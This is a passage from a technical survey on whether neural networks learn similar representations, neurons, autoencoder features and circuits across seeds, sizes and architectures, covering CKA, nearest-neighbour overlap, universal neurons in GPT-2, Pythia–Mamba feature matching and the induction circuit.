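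That variation disappears if a network is large enough to learn every frequency. He and colleagues trained a network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, and its neurons covered all 11 frequencies. Two such networks would have the same set of features, although the seed would still determine which neuron learned which frequency. Strong universality can therefore fail in a small network and hold in a larger one trained on the same task. This somewhat supports the idea that larger networks become more alike, but the task has only 11 frequencies to learn.

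These networks are not a reliable guide to how much language models vary. No relabelling of English words leaves the language unchanged, so training may favour some features more strongly in a language model, which would make models vary less. The permutation networks are a closer comparison because their representations differ in size and usefulness, yet the seed still affected which ones they learned. But language also involves many overlapping tasks and allows approximate solutions, which could make circuits more varied. Chughtai and colleagues did not test larger models or practical tasks, and the studies of clocks and pizzas cover only modular addition.

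Researchers also lack a list of the possible solutions for language like the one they have for a finite group. They can rarely identify the algorithm a language model has learned, so many comparisons between large networks use similarity measures that do not require knowing it.

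## Comparing whole representations across architectures, tasks and scales

Here, a representation is the list of activations that a layer produces for an input. To measure how similar two networks are, researchers give both the same inputs and check whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. This does not require matching individual neurons, so the networks can have different numbers of them.

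### A global measure and a local one

Suppose that three networks have two neurons each and receive pictures of a white cat, a black dog, a white car and a black truck. These activations are invented:

| Picture | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cat | (2, 1) | (2.2, −0.4) | (1, 2) |
| Black dog | (2, −1) | (1, −2) | (1, −2) |
| White car | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
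| Black truck | (−2, −1) | (−2.2, 0.4) | (−1, −2) |

The dot product of two pictures' activations measures how similar the pictures are in a given network. In network A, the cat scores 3 with the dog, −3 with the car and −5 with the truck. Network B's activations are A's rotated by about 37°, so every pair has the same score as in A, even though none of B's neurons matches one in A. In network C, the cat scores −3 with the dog and 3 with the car, because C groups the pictures mainly by colour.

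*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares all these scores at once. If K(i, j) is the score of pictures i and j in one network and L(i, j) is their score in the other, then

CKA = Σ K(i, j) × L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

Each sum covers every pair of pictures, including each picture paired with itself. "Centred" means researchers first subtract each neuron's average activation, which is already zero here. Networks A and B have a CKA of 1, the maximum. Networks A and C have a CKA of 128/272, or about 0.47.

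*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) describes CKA as a global measure, in contrast to local measures, which consider only nearest neighbours. To calculate the overlap of nearest neighbours, researchers list the k inputs most similar to a given input in each network and calculate the share the two lists have in common. They then average this share over all inputs. With k = 1, networks A and B have an overlap of 1, because both pair the cat with the dog and the car with the truck. A and C have an overlap of 0, because C pairs the cat with the car. The CKA of A and C is above 0 because it also counts the pairs on which they agree, such as the cat and the truck.

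### Do more capable models agree more?

Huh and colleagues used the overlap of nearest neighbours to compare 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. They grouped the models by performance on a benchmark of varied visual tasks. The models in the best groups had similar representations, while the weaker models' representations varied more.

They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the pictures' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. More detailed captions also increased the overlap. The closest matches were with CLIP models, which are vision models trained on pictures and text together.

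The trend was clear, but the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours for each of 1,024 inputs, the two models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours per input, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference between the models. The trend also depended on the measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had found only "a very weak trend" with CKA, even between models that handled the same kind of data.

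### Correcting for chance

Two networks can score highly on CKA even if they have nothing in common. One reason is their width, the number of neurons in a layer. With many neurons and few inputs, the activations for any two inputs tend to be almost unrelated. In both networks, each input then resembles almost no input but itself, and this shared pattern raises their CKA. If two networks with d neurons each produced independent random activations for n inputs, their CKA would be about d/(n + d), or 0.5 when d equals n.

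The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so a high score by luck is more likely.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both by shuffling the inputs, so that each picture is paired with a random caption, and then recalculating the score, including the search for the best pair of layers. Repeating this many times gives a threshold t that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. An original score s becomes (s − t)/(1 − t), or 0 if it is below the threshold. For example, a score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.2.

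The paper applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, again with 1,024 captioned pictures. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. Width and depth therefore seem to explain much of the apparent convergence on this measure, though some correlation remains. Huh and colleagues may have seen so little in CKA, despite the high uncorrected correlation, because scores that rise steadily can have a high correlation even if the rise is small.

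The overlap of nearest neighbours held up much better, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Its chance level is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on the number of neurons. In a further test, the models increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on a shared overall geometry.

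### Larger collections of pictures

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are about 1 per cent of the collection, so the comparison is not very local. If the collection contains only two pictures of cars, two models may both match them as nearest neighbours because nothing else is closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Back into Plato's Cave* that when there are many cars to choose from, the vision model may pick one in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that names the same model of car.

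Koepke and colleagues tested this by searching for neighbours in much larger collections. With k = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, but it means only about one shared neighbour for every 12 inputs. When they instead set k to 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap remained stable. The models' representations therefore match on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

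The trend with capability also appeared only in the broad comparison. With a million inputs, it vanished for k = 10 but returned when k was 1 per cent of the collection.

It is less clear whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models with the original 1,024 inputs. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the stronger recent models did not match a vision model as closely as the earlier trend predicted. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend persists in newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough, but agrees that a language model and a vision model remain much less alike than two models for the same kind of data.

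Some of these disagreements arise because "similar" can mean several things. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by listing all the similarity criteria they meet. This would at least make clear which claim a result supports.

The results from larger collections of inputs are somewhat encouraging for interpretability researchers who extrapolate from one language model to another. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, pairs of models for the same kind of data still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 with millions of inputs. These pairs included two sizes of the language model OpenLLaMA and two vision models from different families, DINOv2 and CLIP.

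Koepke and colleagues also gave long descriptions of ImageNet pictures to six language models from different families. Within each category, such as a single breed of dog, they measured the distance between each pair of descriptions in each model. The rank correlations between models ranged from 0.94 to 0.98, so even within a category, the models ranked the distances in nearly the same order.

That is strong agreement, but it does not show how much of the similarity comes from training. Two descriptions with many words in common could be close together in almost any network, including one with random weights. Shuffling does not control for this, because it also destroys the similarity that comes from the inputs. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones is a better control.

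### Universal dimensions in vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, included untrained networks in a study of 162 vision models. They calculated a universality score in three steps:

1. They gave each model 22,248 pictures of objects and measured the similarity of every pair in the layer before the output.
2. They broke each model's similarities down into 50 dimensions. A dimension gives every picture a weight of zero or more, and might have high weights for animals or for red things. Two pictures are similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions.
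3. They matched the dimensions of every two models one to one and measured how closely the weights agreed. A dimension's score is its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 models, corrected for chance by shuffling the pictures.

The scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Even repeated analyses of the same model scored only 0.84 against each other, so the most universal dimension reached about 64 per cent of the practical maximum. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks all scored near the bottom of the scale. The similarity between trained models must therefore depend largely on training, not just on the pictures or the architectures.

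The universal dimensions were also easier to understand. Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 pictures with the highest weights on a dimension and asked what they had in common. People saw no common theme in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions and 4 per cent of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped objects by meaning, such as food or animals, or by both meaning and appearance.

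A model's average universality had almost no correlation with its number of parameters or its accuracy on ImageNet. This is surprising given the trend that Huh and colleagues reported, although they measured both capability and similarity differently. The low universality of models trained for a single task, such as removing noise from pictures or estimating depth, does fit their idea that networks converge because they have to do many tasks. These models averaged between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the type of task, while the median for all the models was 0.22.

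Mahner and colleagues concluded that no single difference in architecture, objective or training data explains universality. Their comparisons support this reasonably well for architecture and data, but the evidence on objectives is weaker. Among 64 models trained to classify ImageNet images, architecture had no statistically significant effect, and seven CLIP models trained on different web datasets had very similar scores. In one comparison of ten models, those that had learned to tell images apart scored considerably higher than the rest, but the sample was too small for the difference to be significant after correction.

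Universality was also far from complete. When Mahner and colleagues removed a dimension, their reconstruction of the model's similarities worsened by about the same amount whether the dimension was universal or specific to that model. A researcher who studied only the universal dimensions would therefore miss much of what distinguishes pictures in any given network.

The universal dimensions do have counterparts in brains. Models with more of them better predicted the activity of cells in a visual area of macaque brains (a correlation of 0.74) and human judgments of which of three objects was the odd one out. Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner had reached a similar conclusion in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025), after comparing hundreds of thousands of dimensions from different vision networks with scans of human brains. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most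 universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

Brains and artificial networks develop very differently. By the standard that Powell and Mariscal apply to convergence in biology, this makes the agreement between them better evidence that seeing everyday objects favours certain dimensions in any system. But researchers build vision models for tasks that people care about and test them on pictures of things that people have names for. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not be typical of all the ways a network could represent pictures.

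### Similar representations with different predictions

Small changes to a picture, often invisible to people, can make a classifier mislabel it. Including such altered pictures in training can make a network more robust. In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed that robust networks for a given task are so similar that studying one is enough to understand the others.

Klabunde and colleagues tested this with four similarity measures, including CKA and a version of nearest-neighbour overlap. Among networks trained on ImageNet, the more robust ones had more similar representations by all four measures. With two other image datasets, only the nearest-neighbour measure showed a significant trend. However, the more robust the ImageNet networks were, the less often they predicted the same label.

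Klabunde and colleagues tested whether the most robust ImageNet networks disagree mostly about pictures that they represent differently, and found that they do not. On the three global measures, two networks' representations were more similar for pictures they labelled differently than for pictures they labelled the same. On the nearest-neighbour measure, the representations of differently labelled pictures were only slightly less similar.

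Klabunde and colleagues then removed each network's final layer, which turns the representation into a label, and trained a new one on the same representations. The new layers agreed with each other more often than the originals did, even though they were less accurate and lower accuracy usually means less agreement. Much of the difference therefore lay in how the original final layers used the representations. Klabunde and colleagues recommend using similarity scores for exploration and checking any conclusion with further experiments.

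### What researchers can carry over

The new final layers are probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations to detect some property of the input. If two networks have similar representations, a probe for one can probably be adapted to the other. In the example with four pictures, a researcher could rotate a probe that separates animals from vehicles in network A by the same 37° and get identical results in B. This works for any two networks whose activations have the same dot products for the same inputs, because one set of activations is then a rotation of the other, possibly with a reflection. Researchers can calculate the rotation from both networks' activations on a shared set of inputs.

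Real networks match only approximately, so researchers must still test the probe in the second network. Even a high CKA doesn't guarantee that the probe will work there, because CKA mostly reflects the largest differences between inputs. The property a safety researcher wants to detect, such as whether the model is stating something false, may account for only a small part of the activations. If only the nearest neighbours agree, there may be no suitable rotation, but an input's neighbours in one network should still help predict its neighbours in the other.

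A more direct way to compare networks is to connect them. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, with a simple trained layer in between. The combined network performed well even when one classifier had been trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places, which shows that the second network could use the first one's representation. A similarity score alone does not show this. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

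None of this shows that two networks compute their representations in the same way. One network could memorise all 12,769 sums modulo 113 and another could calculate them with rotations, yet their last layers could have a CKA of 1 if both represented only the answer. Even a match at every layer would show only that the networks reached the same intermediate results for the inputs tested, possibly using different components.

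The results also don't show what a network uses its representation for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured similarity may reflect spurious correlations, and suggests analysing representations by their role in a task. That role matters because the robust classifiers' final layers produced different outputs from nearly the same representations.

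## Matching single neurons and features across networks

Two layers can have a perfect similarity score even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other. A researcher who wants to extrapolate a finding about a particular neuron or feature to other networks therefore needs separate evidence that those networks contain a counterpart.

### Neurons in models that differ only in seed

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 small and, separately, five copies of GPT-2 medium. The copies of each size had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random seed. The team chose these conditions to favour universality, so that the amount they found would be a rough upper limit for networks that differ more.

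They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the other copies whose activation had the highest correlation with its own, much as Li and colleagues had done with image classifiers. But the highest of many thousands of correlations can be fairly high by luck. Two layers may also contain the same information without having any neurons in common. As a baseline, the team therefore replaced the neurons in each layer of the other copy with random mixtures of those neurons, which keeps nearly all the information but scrambles the individual neurons. They then calculated each neuron's excess correlation, which is the average over the other four copies of

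(best correlation with a neuron) − (best correlation with a random mixture)

If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8 and the best mixture has a correlation of 0.2, the neuron's excess is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that they had no principled reason for choosing this threshold.

In one copy of GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3 per cent, were universal. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small, a difference that surprised the team. A neuron's best matches in the other four copies were usually about equally good, with the highest and lowest of the four correlations differing by only 0.05 on average. Whether a neuron has a counterpart therefore seems to depend more on the neuron than on which copy it is compared with.

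The universal neurons were inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few, as one would expect of neurons that respond to a single thing. Most had a clear interpretation. The most common type responded to one word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons responded to a comma in the previous token, to a token's position in the text, to negation or plurals, or to places in Japan.

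Gurnee and colleagues also examined which next tokens each neuron makes more or less likely. Some neurons in the later layers raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and others lower it. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote such sets became more common from about the middle of the network onward, until suppressing neurons suddenly became much more common near the end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. The pattern recurs even though only about one neuron in eighty has a close counterpart, so a researcher could extrapolate it with more confidence than the role of any particular neuron.

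The evidence for some of the more striking neurons comes from fewer models. One neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium copy has almost no direct effect on which token the model favours. When the team fixed its activation at higher values, the model became less certain of its predictions, but the ranking of tokens mostly stayed the same. They found a similar neuron in a copy of GPT-2 small. In some cases, though, a higher activation made the model more certain, so the mechanism may be more complicated.

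### When universal neurons appear and what they do

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. They used 5 million tokens of text and the same threshold of 0.5, but applied it to each pair of copies separately. Universal neurons already made up 4.7 per cent of all neurons a quarter of the way through training, rising to 5.6 per cent at the halfway point and 5.7 per cent at three quarters. The share depends heavily on the threshold. At three quarters, it was 11.3 per cent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4 per cent with a threshold of 0.6.

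More than 80 per cent of the universal neurons remained universal at the next stage. The share was above 90 per cent in the last two layers, while neurons in the middle layers lost their matches more often. Most universal neurons thus form early and keep their matches.

Nandan and colleagues then found that ablating all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, and that those in the first layer mattered most. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, so it is plausible that they matter more than other neurons. Because training penalised large weights, these weights would probably have shrunk if they had not helped to reduce the error.

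The result for the comparison group is harder to believe. The paper reports that removing all the non-universal neurons, about 95 per cent of the total, had little effect. If so, the model could do without nearly all its neurons, which would be a far more important discovery than the existence of universal neurons. The paper does not explain the result, and other researchers should replicate it before anyone concludes that a network's shared neurons account for most of its performance.

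### How researchers match features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a low share of matching neurons does not show that networks have few features in common. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on each network and compare the dictionary entries instead. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. They run the same text through both networks and record how strongly each feature is active on every token.
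2. For each feature in one network, they calculate its correlation with every feature in the other and keep the highest.
3. They repeat the calculation with a random dictionary, or with randomly paired features, to see how high the scores would be by chance.

Researchers can also compare the features' directions, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. This makes sense for two autoencoders trained on the same layer of one network. In separately trained networks, the same direction can mean different things, and the vectors may not have the same number of entries. Pythia-70M, for example, represents each token with 512 numbers and Pythia-160M with 768.

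Keeping the best match for each feature can exaggerate the overlap between two networks, because several features in one may match the same feature in the other. If three features that respond to different colours all match a single colour feature, they count as three matches. Some researchers therefore accept only one-to-one matches.

### Features in different language models

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) examines whether matched features are also arranged in similar ways. For example, if the features for "king" and "queen" have similar directions in one model, they may also have similar directions in the other. The paper compares Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, two generations of Google's Gemma, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3 with Llama 3.1.

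They first paired features by correlation. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to spaces, punctuation and similar tokens, pairs whose most strongly activating tokens had no word in common, and features that shared a partner. Finally, they compared how the remaining directions were arranged, using two similarity measures that rotation does not affect.

Between a middle layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and a middle layer of the 9-billion-parameter version, similarity was 0.70 on one measure, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. On the other measure, which compares the distances between features, it was only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost zero. Middle layers generally matched best. Groups of features with related meanings were often similar too. In one comparison of the two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83 on the first measure, against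 0.15 for shuffled pairs. A group of features for countries also matched well in Pythia, but its similarity between the two generations of Gemma did not differ significantly from chance.

These scores describe only the features that survived the filtering, typically about 20 per cent of the pairs and only 7 per cent for Llama. Lan and colleagues defend the filtering by arguing that some features have no counterpart, and forcing them into pairs would hide the similarity of the rest. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that similar groups of features exist, but a feature picked at random from one model may not belong to such a group.

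The sample of text was also small. The team used 30,000 tokens to pair features from Pythia dictionaries with 32,768 entries. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear about three times, too few for a reliable correlation. The two models in each of these pairs also came from the same developer and split text into the same tokens, so the results provide little evidence about models from different families.

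### Transformers and Mamba

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with Mamba, two models that differ more in architecture. The published version of their paper gives lower averages than the 2024 preprint and adds a random baseline.

| Where each Pythia feature's best match comes from | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A random dictionary with the same size and sparsity | Below 0.2 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
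| Another Pythia model with a different seed | 0.725 |
| Another set of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |

More than 60 per cent of Pythia's features matched a Mamba feature about as well as they matched one in the other Pythia model, with correlations that differed by less than 0.05. Matching features also appeared in a similar order. For example, a feature in the fourth of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to have its match around the eighth of Mamba's 24.

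Neurons matched much less well than autoencoder features. Mamba has no exact equivalent of a transformer's neurons, but the best correlations between those neurons and their closest counterparts in Mamba averaged 0.29. The autoencoders thus revealed similarities that a comparison of neurons would have missed.

Wang and colleagues also compared the circuits behind induction. When a transformer reads "Ada Lovelace", one attention head copies information about "Ada" to the position of "Lovelace". When "Ada" appears again, an induction head finds the position that carries this information and makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

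Mamba has no attention heads. Each of its layers keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, and updates it at every token. Before each update, the layer blends the current token with the three before it. To find out how Mamba completes the sequence, the team ran it on a text and on an altered version in which a different word followed the first "Ada". They then copied parts of the activations from the altered run into the original run and measured how much the score for the right answer fell.

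Replacing the state had the largest effect in layer 17, a smaller effect in layer 20, and hardly any in most other layers. In layer 17, the important information entered the state at the token after "Lovelace", where the blending had combined both names. When "Ada" appeared again, the model retrieved the second name from the state.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two models use the same algorithm, because both link each word to the one before it and look up the link later. But Mamba stores the link one token later than a transformer does. Its design does not require this delay, and the team does not know why it occurs, though they saw signs of it in another task. A researcher who extrapolated the circuit from transformers to Mamba would have been right about the steps but wrong about the components and the token position. The comparison is qualitative and covers a single, relatively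 simple circuit.

### Mismatches that come from the autoencoder

The last row of the table compares a network with itself, so a perfect tool would have produced a correlation of 1. The comparison with Mamba fell short of 1 by 0.319, and 0.194 of that shortfall appears even when the network is the same. A different seed for the language model adds 0.081, and a different architecture adds another 0.044. These effects may not be strictly additive, but the autoencoders seem to cause more of the mismatch than the networks do.

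Features from two autoencoders can fail to match because the autoencoders divide the same content differently. Suppose one dictionary has a feature for European countries that is active on 1 per cent of tokens, and another has four features that are each active on a different quarter of those tokens. If every feature has the same strength whenever it is active, each of the four has a correlation of only 0.50 with the single feature. A researcher who required a correlation of 0.7 would therefore find no match, even if the two networks represented countries identically.

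Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity and found that simpler features had closer matches in other models. This trend was weaker between two autoencoders trained on the same model. If the autoencoders alone caused the trend, it should have been about as strong in that comparison, so some of the mismatch in complex features probably reflects real differences between models.

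Features with a low correlation can also resemble each other. One Pythia feature responds to kinds of intellectual works or parts of them. Its best match in Mamba, with a correlation of only 0.36, responds to long words connected with books, videos and events. The two overlap in theme, but it is debatable whether they are the same feature. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 made no sense.

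*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) cites earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, among others, which found that autoencoders learn different features even if only their random seed changes. These results cast doubt on whether a network has a definite set of features for autoencoders to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that the set may exist even though no single autoencoder's dictionary captures all of it.

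Their theory assumes that a network builds its activations from a fixed set of features, of which only a few are active for any input. A dictionary with m entries has room for only some of them. Under certain conditions, a well-trained dictionary is guaranteed to find feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the feature ranked i is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary leaves out fewer features, which lowers T(m) and extends the guarantee to rarer features. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², for example, a dictionary needs four times as many entries to guarantee twice as many features. In simulations, dictionaries found far more features than the guarantee covers.

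On this theory, larger dictionaries should keep the common features in smaller ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 73 per cent of the directions for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones.

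The team also trained autoencoders on different collections of text. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions matched, depending on the pair of collections. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which activations vary most, usually about 1 per cent of directions matched, and never more than 15 per cent.

Broad features that seem to split up as dictionaries grow may also reappear in larger ones. A feature for words beginning with "a" became harder to find in medium-sized dictionaries, which had separate entries for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", but it reappeared in larger dictionaries. This pattern vanished when the smaller autoencoders could use more entries at a time, so the original limit may have been too low.

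This is good evidence that autoencoders can find a stable core of common features. These comparisons are all within a single network, though, so they do not show that different networks have the same core. They also suggest that differences in rare features between networks are hard to interpret, since two autoencoders may find different rare features even in the same network. This problem may affect a feature for deception, which could well be rare in ordinary text.

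### Matches that come from the text

Autoencoders can also make networks look more alike than training made them. Both networks process the same text, so any feature that follows directly from the text is likely to match. The random dictionary in the table does not control for this, because it shows only how well unrelated features match by chance.

Matches between the simplest features are the most doubtful evidence of universality. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as a vector identifying the current token. Even a transformer with random weights therefore carries information about which word it is processing, and an autoencoder could learn a feature for the word "in" from that information. A match between this feature and one in a trained network shows that both networks received the word, not that they learned to use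 it in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that the features with correlations close to 1 were mostly of this kind.

A better control is to train an autoencoder on an untrained network and count how many of its features match as well as a trained network's do. Mahner and colleagues ran a similar control on vision models, without autoencoders, and the untrained networks scored close to the minimum. This makes it less likely that input statistics explain most matches, but a transformer's residual stream may retain much more of its raw input than a vision model's last layer does.

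This objection applies less to the induction circuit, because a network cannot complete "Ada" with "Lovelace" just by representing the current word, and because the team tested the circuit by intervening on it.

### Do features match only after a rotation?

An autoencoder's encoder detects features in a network's activations, and its decoder holds the features' directions and uses them to rebuild the activations. If two networks have the same features, an autoencoder trained on the first might also be usable to analyse the second. McCann (2026) reports in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that this fails badly but that a single rotation largely repairs it. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, so its findings should be treated as preliminary.

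McCann trained an autoencoder on one of nine Pythia-70M models that differ in their seed, then applied it to the others. McCann measured its performance by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstruction no better than the average activation. The score was negative in all the later layers. For each pair of models, McCann ran both on the same text and calculated the rotation that brought the second model's activations as close as possible to the first's. On the rotated activations, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99. A small transformer trained to match brackets gave similar results.

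The initial failure is not surprising, because networks that start from different random weights are unlikely to settle on the same coordinates. The more interesting claim, that the networks differ by little more than a rotation, has weaker support than the reconstruction scores make it seem. On the bracket-matching network, McCann also tested the autoencoder on random noise with the same average and the same correlations between coordinates as the real activations, and it reconstructed the noise with a score of 0.94 to 0.98. A high score after rotation may therefore reflect little more than a similarity in the overall shapes of the two clouds of activations.

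Comparing the features' activity on the same text is a more direct test. Across the layers of Pythia-70M, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. In the best layer, about half the features had a correlation above 0.5.

McCann presents the rotations as uniformly random because their statistics are almost exactly those of random rotations in 512 dimensions. Fitting a rotation to two unrelated sets of activations could also give a random-looking result, so these statistics do not show that the networks are alike apart from a rotation. Random rotations also conflict with another finding in the paper. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each model, the decoder directions matched with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in most layers, without any rotation applied. If the coordinates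 were randomly rotated, even the best match among several thousand directions should have a similarity of only around 0.2. The directions might match if, say, both autoencoders had started from the same random directions and most had barely moved during training, but then the match would come from the autoencoders rather than the networks.

In a blog post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann objects that earlier studies, including one by Lan and colleagues, judged universality by decoder directions. But Lan and colleagues paired features by their activity, as did Wang and colleagues, so the objection does not undermine either study's matches. McCann invites scrutiny of the claim about random rotations and says nobody has yet tested the account on models with 10 billion parameters or more.

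If the account is right, researchers could move a probe between real networks by rotating it, as in the example with four pictures. A probe that uses the direction w in the first network would use Rᵀw in the second, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. A steering vector v, which researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour, would likewise become Rᵀv in the second network.

McCann took three steering vectors from one Pythia-70M model, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and applied them to the other models without this correction. They changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann calls these effects inverted, but measured only the size of the changes, not their direction. *Features of SAEs are universal* predicts that rotating the vectors makes them work, which is still an open question.

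A rotation can also be used only if both networks represent tokens with the same number of coordinates. Otherwise, researchers need a more general transformation. Either way, they must run the second network on the same text as the first before they can fit the transformation. The method therefore helps only with networks that researchers can already examine, which makes it closer to searching a second species for a known gene than to inferring the gene from ancestry.

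## Comparing circuits by intervention

Two networks can contain matching features but use them for different things. Researchers can detect this with interventions such as ablation, by checking whether the same kind of change has the same effect in both networks. Most such comparisons concern attention heads in transformers, because the tokens a head attends to give a first idea of what it does.

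### How the induction circuit works

The best candidate for a universal circuit in language models is the induction circuit, which completes "Ada" with "Lovelace" if the full name has occurred earlier in the text. In a transformer, it works in four steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head has copied information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Lovelace" therefore carries the information that its own token is "Lovelace" and that the token before it was "Ada".
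2. In a later layer, an induction head computes a vector called a query at the second "Ada" and a vector called a key at every earlier position. The dot product of the query and a key is that position's score. A position scores highly if the token before it was the same as the current token.
3. The head converts the scores to attention weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If "Lovelace" scores 5 and 19 other positions score 0, "Lovelace" gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 19), or 89 per cent of the attention.
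4. The head copies information about "Lovelace" to the current position, which makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because the position of "Lovelace" holds no information about "Ada" until the previous-token head has acted, so before then no key from that position could match the query. Completing repeated names and phrases helps with next-token prediction, which gives researchers a reason to expect the circuit in a transformer they have not examined, regardless of how often they have found it in others.

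Researchers have often found induction heads in different models. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) traces the first description of them to a two-layer transformer that had attention heads but no MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then reported them in models of many sizes, where they formed after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens of training. Mamba, which is not a transformer, has a similar circuit. Researchers agree less about what else induction heads do, such as how directly they help a model learn from examples in its prompt.

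### One algorithm, changing heads

Many comparisons of networks use a slightly harder task, indirect-object identification. The model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers first mapped a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. Some heads, including previous-token and induction heads, help detect that "John" occurs twice. Subject-inhibiting heads use this to steer the later name-moving heads away from "John", and the name-moving heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the end of the text.

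In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for this circuit in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many stages of training. They also studied three other tasks: choosing a year later than a given one, matching a pronoun to a name, and matching a verb to its subject.

They treated each model as a set of connected components (attention heads and MLPs). For each connection, they estimated how much the output would change if that connection carried activations from a corrupted prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John". They then kept the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance while all other connections carried corrupted activations. A circuit that passes such a test is called *faithful*.

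Name-moving heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training at every model size, during or just before performance on the task rose. Individual heads sometimes lost their function later in training, but performance did not fall, because other heads did the same job. Small and large models tended to use the same algorithm and types of heads, although the larger models' circuits had more components.

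Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small, the heads were already known to lower the probability of the correct name. In Pythia, they mostly lower the probability of the wrong name, which improves performance. They are recognisably the same component in both models but have different roles, like the cryptochromes of flies and mammals.

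Tigges and colleagues conclude that circuits from small models can be informative about larger ones. Their results support this within the Pythia family, whose models differ in size but share a training recipe. The evidence that the algorithm stays the same comes mainly from the indirect-object task. It also relies on scoring heads for functions already known from other models, so the comparison could miss a head with an unfamiliar function, even one that was important only in the larger models.

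### Nine seeds at four sizes

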